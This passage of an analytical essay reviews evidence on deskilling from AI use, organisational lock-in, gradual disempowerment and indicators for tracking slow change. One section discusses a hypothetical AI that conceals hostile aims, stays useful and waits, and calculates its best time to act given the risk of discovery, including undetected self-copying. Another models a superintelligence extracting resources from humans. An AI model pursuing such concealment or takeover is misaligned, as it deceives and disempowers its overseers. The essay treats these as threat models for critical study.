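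The students who gained had mostly asked the chatbot to explain things. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays on the first day but had lost that advantage a week later, though they were only 9 per cent of the AI users and had chosen to work this way. These results may differ from those of Liu and colleagues mostly because of what the AI replaced. People get better at fractions through practice, which the assistant did for them. For someone who knows nothing about gene editing, reading a good explanation is a faster way to learn than writing an essay.

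In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a fictional company's problem and write to the boss about it. With AI, people with less education improved by 1.24 standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical distance between a person's score and the average). When the researchers removed the AI and asked about the same case, these people were still 0.17 standard deviations ahead of similar people who had never had it, about a seventh of the original gain. This may reflect memory of one case more than a new skill, but there was no sign of harm.

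The best workplace evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. New agents who had the assistant were as fast after two months as those without it were after eight to ten.

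The assistant occasionally broke down for minutes or hours, leaving agents to work without it. During large outages, they still finished chats roughly 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they started using it. The gain was larger after three months of use than after one, which is consistent with learning. It appeared among agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

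These results deserve weight because the agents were doing their real jobs and nobody had staged the outages. But the outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and they pool agents of all experience levels. They also measure how long a chat lasted, not whether the customer's problem was solved. Most importantly, the assistant normally made no suggestions in 30 to 40 per cent of chats, and agents ignored many of its suggestions in the rest, so they had never stopped practising. An assistant that answered customers by itself would have taught them much less.

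A trial with 133 patent lawyers is less encouraging for beginners. Riva and colleagues report that an AI drafting tool improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' while they were using it. After three months, the researchers set a different task without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who had not, but the juniors showed neither a gain nor a decline on average. Perhaps senior lawyers can see why a suggested clause is good and remember it, while juniors notice the clause without understanding why it is good.

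### Doctors before, during and after

Most of these studies involve people learning something new. The best-known evidence on whether experts lose an old skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen in real time.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced such a system. The research team, led by Krzysztof Budzyń, looked only at procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

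The study was observational and did not randomly assign which procedures went without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have affected the results. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

A Norwegian trial comes closer to a proper withdrawal test and found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with AI, then fell to 36.3 without it. The apparent lasting gain disappeared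 once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each procedure, because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The six experienced doctors' rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent across the three phases.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Both teams reported an odds ratio, where 1 means that the odds of finding a growth did not change. For experienced doctors in Norway, it was 0.93 after the AI was withdrawn, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A true value of around 0.8 would fit both, and would mean a real loss, but a smaller one than the Polish figure suggests. The Norwegian experts may also have had little benefit to lose, since the AI had not helped them. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both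 studies, told Lenharo that researchers need more studies to confirm deskilling.

Neither result settles much about large language models, which do far more of the work than a marker on a screen.

### Handing over judgement

People can keep their professional skills and still let a chatbot decide what they believe or whom they marry. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic during the study. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

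The study calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. A severe case might be an assistant confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for distorted belief, or a user handing over decisions in many areas of life, for distorted action.

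Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written ("it wasn't me"). They found users acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They regard these figures as lower bounds because people often don't come back to complain.

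When events are this rare, small rating errors matter a lot. A classifier that wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent from errors alone. When the researchers checked their classifier, over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Still, even a rate of 0.076 per cent would amount to 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million in total.

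In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the kind of people who send ratings may have changed. Users also rated the conversations with this potential more favorably than average. If companies train their models on such ratings, they could make the problem worse even as their customers become more satisfied.

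The study also rated "reliance and dependency", from users who treat AI as one tool among many to users who cannot get through the day without it. These ratings are based on what people write, so they are closer to a survey than to a test of how people cope when AI is taken away. The framework counts losing a skill as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so a sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars would not count as disempowered.

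Sharma and colleagues link their findings to gradual disempowerment. They expect teams of people and AI to compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people. If those teams win because they are faster, and the humans in them have stopped exercising their own values, important work could drift away from what anyone wants. The argument is plausible, but the data don't test it, because they cover one week of separate conversations and cannot show whether a person deferred more over several months.

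### How organisations lose abilities

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its members forget it. Suppose a tenth of the tax office's inspectors leave each year, and all their replacements learn the job only with software. After n years, the share of inspectors who have ever worked by hand is 0.9ⁿ, or 48 per cent after seven years and 21 per cent after fifteen. The share falls faster if the oldest inspectors leave first. Testing whether individual inspectors have forgotten the skill would not detect this loss, because those who stay are as good as they ever were.

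Written procedures go out of date too. An inspector using a manual from year two would find instructions for forms the office has since abolished and a case-handling system it has switched off. Some of the knowledge may have moved to the supplier. The customer-support assistant, for instance, learned from the conversations of the company's best agents and spread their methods to newcomers, but those methods then existed partly in someone else's software. Riva and colleagues argue that whether the organisation can access knowledge, check it and move it elsewhere matters more than whether people or machines hold it.

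There is little direct evidence of how dependence on AI affects organisations. Riva and colleagues acknowledge that they infer these effects from studies of individuals. One of their untested predictions is that teams will suffer more in an outage if they have relied on shared AI tools instead of practising the skills or keeping a written record of the knowledge those tools supply. The closest real case predates generative AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was removed, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

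Dependence on AI is a bigger problem when many organisations share a supplier. If a tax office's software fails, the office could borrow inspectors from a neighbouring region, unless that region uses the same supplier and its software has failed too. A withdrawal test on one office while the others run normally would therefore underestimate the loss from a general failure. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of this risk in health care, infrastructure and public safety, where many institutions may buy the same AI system.

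### Outages as accidental tests

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region disrupted online services around the world for about fifteen hours, including those of Britain's tax authority and several British banks. The outage showed how widely organisations shared a supplier. Many of their customers could wait until the next day, so it did not show how badly the organisations would manage without that supplier for a month.

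In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the changes. Rival airlines that had received the same update recovered sooner. An organisation's recovery time thus depends heavily on its own arrangements, and a supplier's downtime record would have missed nearly all of Delta's loss.

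Neither failure involved AI, and neither tested whether people had lost skills, since Delta's pilots could still fly. People also expect outages to end, so they postpone work that they would have to relearn if the system were gone for good. Outages are useful for measuring the initial drop in performance and how quickly systems restart, but measuring how long it takes to rebuild a skill requires a longer interruption or regular drills.

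### From weeks to decades

Except in the colonoscopy trial, which ran for three and a half years, and among the accountants, people in these studies lost access to AI after using it for minutes, weeks or a few months. Nobody can extrapolate from a six-point loss after ten minutes of use to the effect over a career. The loss may stop growing after a day, or people may get used to switching between working with AI and without it. The loss may also grow in ways that no short trial could detect, because nearly everyone in these trials had been to school before chatbots existed.

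Medical educators have begun to use the term "never-skilling" for when a trainee never acquires a skill in the first place. This could matter more than forgetting a skill. The Polish doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and could presumably recover their skills with practice. A doctor who had always worked with AI would have no earlier skill to recover, and if all the teachers had trained the same way, there might be nobody to learn from. Riva and colleagues cite an economic model in which accurate AI advice reduces people's effort to learn until their shared general knowledge wears away. They describe this as a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed.

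AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. The Turkish trial tested a chatbot that got half its answers wrong. A more accurate one would give pupils less reason to check its work, but it could also teach them better, so researchers can't predict from the trial whether pupils would learn more or less with it. As AI gets more reliable, people may also work without it less often, so a loss of skill could grow for years before anyone noticed.

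Over decades, it will become harder to find a comparison group for studies of dependence on AI. Experimenters can still recruit adults who learned to write, program or read a scan without AI, but in thirty years there may be few left. The Norwegian researchers could run their trial because Norway's national register of colonoscopies showed how many growths each doctor had found before the AI was introduced. An organisation that adopts AI without first measuring its unaided performance can still find out later how it performs with the system off, but it will not know how well it performed before adoption.

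## When gradual build-up becomes irreversible

An organisation that has forgotten how to work without AI can usually learn again if it has money, time and teachers. Lock-in occurs when a situation has become too costly or difficult to undo. According to Jedlička, it often depends less on a technology's merits than on money already spent, habits inside organisations and the need to match what everyone else uses.

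### Cost, ability and will

Sometimes people know how to undo a change and want to, but the expense or disruption stops them. Jedlička notes that American railways had more than twenty gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Most Southern railways kept a wider gauge, because a company that changed alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. In 1886 they agreed on a date to switch, and over two days their crews moved one rail inwards along more than 11,000 miles of track. This kind of lock-in can end quickly once enough people agree to change at the same time.

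In other cases, nobody is left who knows how to undo the change. In the 2000s, the United States wanted to refurbish nuclear warheads containing a material code-named Fogbank, but found that it no longer knew how to make the material. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Working out the process again took years and was possible only because the country still had plenty of chemists.

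People may also stop wanting to undo a change, and then having the money to undo it won't help. This can be healthy, as with the eradication of smallpox. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, so the approval of a generation that grew up with a change is weak evidence that the change was good. Their approval would count for more if they could still hear the case against the change and act on it if it persuaded them.

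### Electricity

Few people regard electrification as a loss of human control, even though societies are locked into electricity in all three ways. No rich country could give it up without more hardship than its people would accept, few hospitals employ anyone who could run a ward without it, and hardly anyone wants to try living without it.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call humanity permanently disempowered if it loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. Delegating work does not by itself meet this definition, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing what they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. People have kept all three with electricity. Countries are locked into using it, but governments can still break up a power company, cap its prices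 or change its fuel, as Germany did when it closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023.

Electric motors also made factory workers more productive without removing the need for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* expects something similar of AI if it turns out to be a normal technology. Its harms, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies, and drastic measures to guard against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could remove the need for people.

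### Why institutions serve people

People steer economies and states on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have influence because these systems cannot run without them, and that this second source of influence matters more and is easier to overlook. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and consumers get most of their money by working. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers built schools and extended political rights. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which Kulveit and colleagues see as a substantial cause of the move to democracy two generations later. Even harmful ideologies needed living believers, so the ones that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

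One objection is that being needed does not guarantee decent treatment. Plantation owners in the American South needed enslaved workers and treated them brutally. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things to people they depended on, but claim that this dependence sets a limit, because a system that fails to support basic human needs eventually collapses. That limit protects very little, since most of what people in rich countries would mind losing goes well beyond basic needs. They owe much of it to laws and organised movements, though a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers.

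Rich countries also look after people whose work nobody needs, such as pensioners. Pensioners can vote, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. So deliberate controls can protect people who have no economic leverage. Nobody knows whether this would still work if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position, with no large group of workers to support them.

### The comparison with oil states

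Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, are the nearest thing to a test of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues draw on 1987 work by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani that describes two ways such income frees a government from depending on its citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the income to buy the loyalty of groups that could remove it, such as the army and the social elite.

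The historical evidence is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found no such general effect. Norway was a firmly established democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's financial independence if they are in place first.

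Comparing a heavily automated state to an oil state overstates the danger in one respect and understates it in another. A country without large AI companies might lose its income from workers without gaining any AI revenue, so its government would be poorer rather than more independent. But every oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, and a government that could replace them as well would not have that constraint.

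### Whether AI removes the need

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. Someone using a calculator still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to decide what to do as well as do it, across nearly all mental work, which would leave displaced workers with no other work to move to.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments or investment income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Wages may be a poor early indicator of either outcome. In a simplified model they present, wages grow at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

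Economists' standard reply, that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, guarantees only that human work has some price. Even a producer who is better at everything gains by concentrating on what it does best and leaving some tasks to others. But if a machine can do an hour of a person's work for ten cents, no employer who cares only about the result will pay more than that. Some jobs would escape this because customers want a human to do them, as they may with nursing or football, but these jobs seem unlikely to support a whole population.

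People could also live on shares in the companies that own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning shares would preserve people's power. They cite an argument by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position. But the aristocrats declined slowly and many stayed rich, so their example supports the prediction of relative disempowerment much better than that of absolute disempowerment.

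### What competition does to those who hold back

A company or country that chooses to keep people in charge when AI could do the work better may lose out to rivals that don't. Suppose a haulage firm has its staff review every decision its software makes, which adds 5 per cent to its costs in a trade where profits are 3 per cent of sales. If its rivals skip the review and customers can't tell the difference, the firm can't charge more to cover it and loses money. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies throughout the economy to face this kind of pressure, and states to face similar pressure from military and economic rivalry.

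A law that binds every competitor removes the penalty for holding back. A shop that refuses to employ ten-year-olds loses no trade to its rivals if they can't employ them either. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and that a rule in one country doesn't bind competitors abroad. The countries whose people had lost the most influence might then have the strongest economies.

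Jedlička doubts that AI will spread uniformly. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt it at different speeds because their laws and labour markets differ. A country that adopted it late would still have people who could do the work and teach it to others. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be global, at least for some decades, but it would no longer apply if the slower countries became too poor or weak to keep adopting AI at their own pace.

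Competition could also make the process much faster. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a scenario in which many AI systems act on their own with goals such as making as much money as possible, and predicts that people would quickly lose control of events and, soon afterwards, of real resources. If so, people might not have decades of slow build-up in which to notice that they have lost skills.

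### When one safeguard weakens another

People usually expect the state to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between companies, the state and public opinion can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and popular culture.

A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. For instance, if a tax on AI revenue funded an income for everyone, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct power would guard against such a government, but it would leave policy more exposed to any manipulation of voters.

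Tobacco is an awkward example for this argument, because the industry eventually lost. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and little more than a tenth do now. Doctors, courts and campaigners defeated a rich industry with political and cultural influence. But this took half a century, and the industry never had the means to replace the doctors. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest here. They show convincingly that safeguards could fail together, but much less convincingly that this would happen. People who lost their economic leverage could still vote, go to court and organise for some time, and could use those powers before losing them too.

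### Harms that add up to a collapse

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can lose their influence without any breakdown, even while the economy is booming. But Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk ends in a breakdown, when a weakened society meets a shock it could once have survived.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society could survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to repair. For instance, a government that nobody trusts will have trouble persuading people to follow emergency instructions during a blackout.

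The final event before a collapse can mislead investigators. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units and loses four units of that capacity each year. A shock of 40 units in year ten does no lasting damage, because the society can still absorb 60. The same shock in year twenty causes collapse, because only 20 units are left. Investigators who looked only at the second shock would find nothing unusual about it. If repairs restored four units a year, there would be no decline, so the prediction of collapse depends on whether damage outpaces repair. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is downwards, and she does not specify the critical threshold.

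Most steps towards gradual disempowerment benefit someone, for example by making a tax office cheaper to run. The steps in Kasirzadeh's story are mostly harms, including fraud, unemployment and surveillance, so people would have more reason to complain and a better chance of making someone fix them. A collapse that shut down the data centres would also make human work necessary again. The survivors might be much worse off than the comfortable, powerless people in the gradual disempowerment scenario, but they would regain some leverage if they still had the skills to do that work.

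### An AI that waits

Neither scenario requires a hostile machine, but Yampolskiy's argument that an AI might wait for decades assumes one. Such an AI would have no natural lifespan, so it would lose little by waiting. Meanwhile, it would become part of power grids, telecommunications, finance, health care and supply chains, and people would adopt it willingly because it was useful. It could also nudge policy through its advice. By the time it acted openly, people would depend on it too heavily to resist. If an AI could wait like this, a long record of good behaviour would be much less reassuring.

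Even an AI with no lifespan may do better to act early, because someone could discover or replace it while it waits. Suppose its attempt would have a 10 per cent chance of success today, and each year of waiting cuts the remaining chance of failure by a tenth. If the risk of discovery or replacement is 3 per cent a year, it does best to act after thirteen years; if the risk is 20 per cent, after three. It would wait thirty years only if the yearly risk were about 0.4 per cent. Developers currently replace their leading models much more often than that, so an AI could wait for decades only if its successors kept its aims or nobody noticed that it had copied itself elsewhere.

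Greater intelligence also may not give much advantage in plans that run for decades. Weather forecasters with powerful computers easily beat simple methods at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a few months ahead, nobody does much better than the seasonal average. Politics and business may be similar, because so many people react to one another that small surprises soon upset an elaborate plan. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who later became doctors scored higher on average than those who became politicians or chief executives, which suggests that reasoning ability is not what limits people in long-term leadership.

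Besides, a scheming AI would face people with AI tools that write secure software, look for intruders and analyse its proposals. Tools built for short, checkable tasks would not need long-term aims of their own. If those tools had most of the capabilities that make AI powerful, an AI with a thirty-year plan might have little advantage over the people using them.

These doubts count heavily against a detailed secret plan but less against patience itself. "Be useful and wait" is a simple strategy that doesn't require forecasting who will win an election in 2045. The Swedish figures are weak evidence too, since who becomes a leader depends on charm, connections and luck as well as intelligence, and nobody in the data had intelligence far beyond the human range. How much AI tools help also depends on whether people can judge their advice. An executive who approves every recommendation because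 checking takes too long is not really competing with the machine.

### A powerful AI that keeps people alive

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the same assumption of patience. He imagines an AI far more capable than any human, which gives no weight to human welfare and which nobody can punish or escape. It wants zinc, which people produce. It can seize everything at once, leaving people little reason to produce more, or it can do what Thompson calls taxation, and take a moderate amount each year so that people have enough to carry on.

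Let S be what the AI gains by seizing everything in the first year, s what it can seize in each later year, and T its yearly tax. Let δ be the value today of one unit of zinc next year, so that a patient AI has a δ close to 1. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore prefers to tax if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose a powerful AI can either seize 100 units now and get 5 in each later period, or tax 30 units every period. It taxes whenever its discount factor, the weight it gives the next period relative to the current one, is at least 0.74. At 0.95, taxation is worth 600 units and seizure 195. Some safety researchers recommend building AI with short-term aims because such systems should seek less power, but Thompson concludes that attempts to do so could make a powerful AI more destructive.

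The result depends on Thompson's assumption that s is smaller than T. Suppose that, after displacing people, the AI can use their land and energy to produce 40 units a year. Then s is 40, and the threshold for δ rises to 70/60, or about 1.17, which no amount of patience can reach. At a δ of 0.95, seizure is now worth 860 units and taxation still 600, and greater patience only widens the gap. Thompson defends his assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence would have better things to do than make zinc. But people also take up land and energy, and the AI would keep them only if their output was worth more to it than those resources. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people's output will stop being worth that much.

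Thompson also considers a worse case for humanity, in which an AI has only one chance to steal. People can then refuse to produce more than they need for themselves until the AI pays them in advance. In a milder case, several AIs compete, and people can threaten to move from one to another. In both cases, people keep their bargaining power only because they produce something of value to the AI.

Even if Thompson is right, people would survive but not regain control. He notes that the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people, since a patient owner would keep them productive. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, a well-fed population with no realistic way to change its ruler would be permanently disempowered. Thompson's model is therefore a fairly good argument against extinction while human work remains valuable, but it is not an argument against lock-in.

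### How technology becomes part of society

Jedlička's objection about missing feedback is part of a wider criticism that accounts of gradual loss treat society as passive. People interpret a new technology, organise for or against it and build institutions around it, and this changes which technology they end up with. Workers resisted mechanisation by smashing textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and demanded rules to protect their work. Jedlička thinks that AI may provoke stronger resistance than earlier machines because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and better able to organise.

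The same process can also deepen lock-in. Jedlička expects a group of "AI-loyalists" to form among people whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and to oppose those who have lost work or freedom because of it. Some people may also become attached to AI companions or carers and defend them. Developers' early choices about training data, or about whether to let anyone download a model, can also have lasting effects on later systems and the businesses that grow up around them.

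Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. Fear of losing control could then prevent that loss, or it could lead to a violent conflict that ends with one side in permanent control. Jedlička does not claim to know which is more likely.

Jedlička is right that a scenario without politics is incomplete. But his historical examples show that people resist, not that they win, since mechanisation continued after the machine-breakers lost. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. Much would then depend on what people could still do by that time. A government elected in 2055 to take tax collection back from AI would fail if no one could train new inspectors.

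### Decay, repair and thresholds

A simple model shows how a loss of skill can become permanent without any visible break. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can check a bridge design without AI. Each year a tenth of them retire or get out of practice, and a training programme adds 100 new ones, so the number stays at 1,000. If the government halves the programme to 50 a year, the number falls towards 500 and levels off there, because a tenth of 500 is 50. The country loses half its capacity but can regain it by restoring the programme.

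The model so far has no point of no return, but it gains one if training needs teachers. Suppose the training programme needs at least 300 engineers to run, and the government closes it completely. After eleven years there are 314 engineers, so a new government can reopen the programme at 50 places a year and the number starts to rise. After twelve years there are 282, too few to run the programme, and the number keeps falling even if the government offers unlimited money. People checking bridges would notice no difference between the eleventh year and the twelfth.

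In practice the threshold would be less sharp. The government could hire teachers from abroad or bring people out of retirement, and AI might teach the old methods well. Each would lower the number of engineers needed, and a country that had kept good records might have no threshold at all. Whether there is a point of no return depends on how people relearn a skill, so researchers can't tell from the speed of its disappearance alone.

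### Sahoo's simulation

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) puts dates on such a threshold for governments. It describes a government that has AI as capable as people at every task. The AI draws attention to dramatic short-term problems, and officials move money and experts away from prevention to deal with them. Human judgement comes to look slow and expensive, so the government delegates more decisions, and its staff become less able to question the results. The AI keeps pursuing the values it started with, even after people's values have changed.

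Sahoo's simulation puts the point of no return 15 to 20 years away without countermeasures, and 25 to 35 years away with the usual safeguards, such as formal ways to challenge an AI's decisions. Sahoo concludes that these safeguards delay the loss of human control but don't prevent it.

In the model, C stands for the government's capacity to question and change the AI's recommendations. Each year's capacity is the previous year's multiplied by

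1 − δD − α.

Here D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and δ is the yearly loss that full delegation causes, which Sahoo sets at 8 per cent. This δ is unrelated to Thompson's. A further yearly loss, α, set at 9 per cent, applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. With full delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year.

The equation has no term for training, recruitment or any other recovery, so capacity can never rise. It can at best stay level, if the government delegates nothing and keeps its staff practising their skills. Sahoo finds a point of no return for every set of parameters tested and takes this as a sign that the finding is robust, but any quantity that keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage will eventually fall below any threshold above zero. The simulation therefore can't show whether loss of control is inevitable, because the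 equation is built so that lost capacity never comes back.

The dates depend on the threshold, which Sahoo does not quantify. The table shows how many years capacity takes to fall below various levels if the government delegates everything from the start and never uses its own capacity. The three columns use Sahoo's slow, middle and fast rates of loss.

| Threshold, as a share of original capacity | Slow (5% a year) | Middle (17% a year) | Fast (30% a year) |
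|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 20% | 32 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 45 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| 5% | 59 years | 17 years | 9 years |

Sahoo's results are 40 to 50 years for the slow rates, 15 to 20 for the middle ones and 8 to 12 for the fast ones. The headline figure of 15 to 20 years corresponds to a threshold of roughly 2 to 6 per cent of original capacity under full delegation. The same equation gives four years if a government is considered helpless at 50 per cent of its original capacity.

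A small amount of recovery changes the outcome. If training restored two percentage points of the original capacity each year, then even at the middle rates capacity would level off at about 12 per cent, above a 10 per cent threshold. With five points a year, it would level off at 29 per cent. A government at either level would not be healthy, but it would still have people who could train others.

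Sahoo's figures for safeguards are also inconsistent. The text gives 25 to 35 years, while a chart in the same paper gives 25 years, plus or minus four. The chart also shows capacity recovering under all of Sahoo's proposed reforms combined, a result the published equation can't produce.

The evidence for the rates of loss is weak. Sahoo takes them from research on outsourcing, organisational memory and skill loss, none of which measured a government handing decisions to AI. Some of the citations don't match the claims they are meant to support. Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for a monthly loss of complex skills, and cites a 1989 book for an 8 per cent yearly loss of ability when Britain privatised prisons, though the book came out three years before Britain's first privately run prison opened.

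Sahoo looks for the same pattern in US federal spending. By his classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. His percentages for this fall, from 86 to 52, make sense only as shares of the prevention and emergency programmes he selected, which total about $175 billion in both years. He describes them as shares of all federal spending, but that was about $2.7 trillion in 2007. A lasting shift of money towards emergencies would fit his account, but it had nothing to do with AI for most of that period, and budget figures do not show what the remaining staff could still do.

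Better estimates would need data on recovery as well as loss. Researchers could study offices that outsourced a task and later took it back. They could record how many experienced people were left, who taught the newcomers, and how long the office took to return to its old standard.

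## Indicators and triggers for slow change

An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly to show whether a slow change is under way. A trigger is a value of that indicator, agreed in advance, that requires a stated action once it is crossed. The hypothetical tax office could have counted each January how many of its 300 inspectors could still assess a company return without software. It could have set a trigger of 150, below which it had to expand its training school. At the turnover of a tenth a year assumed earlier, the count would have fallen to 143 after seven years, about when the office closed the school.

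### Measuring the same thing for decades

The record of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii is among the best long-run indicators. Charles David Keeling began it in 1958, before most governments cared about the result, so there is an early baseline. He and his successors kept measuring the same gas in the same place, and no company that emitted carbon dioxide could alter the readings. But for most of that time the readings triggered no action, and no government had promised to do anything in particular when they reached 350 or 400 parts per million.

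Social statistics are easier to distort. British governments changed how they counted unemployed benefit claimants about thirty times in the 1980s and 1990s, and most of the changes lowered the total. With AI, the definition can shift without anyone intending it, because "using AI" covers far more in 2026 than it did in 2016. A count of users also stops being informative once nearly everyone uses AI. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). That figure can't rise much further, even if the banks hand far more of their work to AI.

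### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence in all three areas. The economic ones have the most data, since statistical offices already publish labour's share of national output. But that share measures pay rather than control over decisions. A trader who approves whatever orders the software suggests still draws a salary. The share could also hold steady if the total pay of a few thousand AI engineers rose by as much as everyone else's fell.

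Kulveit and colleagues would therefore add AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital. No statistical office publishes such a figure, and it is hard to define. If a law firm charges £1,000 for a contract and pays its AI supplier £10, AI's share measured by spending is 1 per cent. But if the lawyers could have drafted only half as many contracts without AI, its share is arguably 50 per cent. Competition between suppliers could lower the spending share even as the lawyers lost the ability to draft contracts themselves. Spending similarly understates dependence on electricity, on which Americans spend only about 2 per cent of national output.

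Two other proposed indicators are the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. Nobody collects either across an economy. The closest available data come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that about three quarters of firms in the survey's third round, published in November 2024, were using AI. Most of the uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but firms called only a small fraction fully autonomous. The many partly autonomous uses could include both cases where a loan officer thinks through every application and cases where the officer approves them without review.

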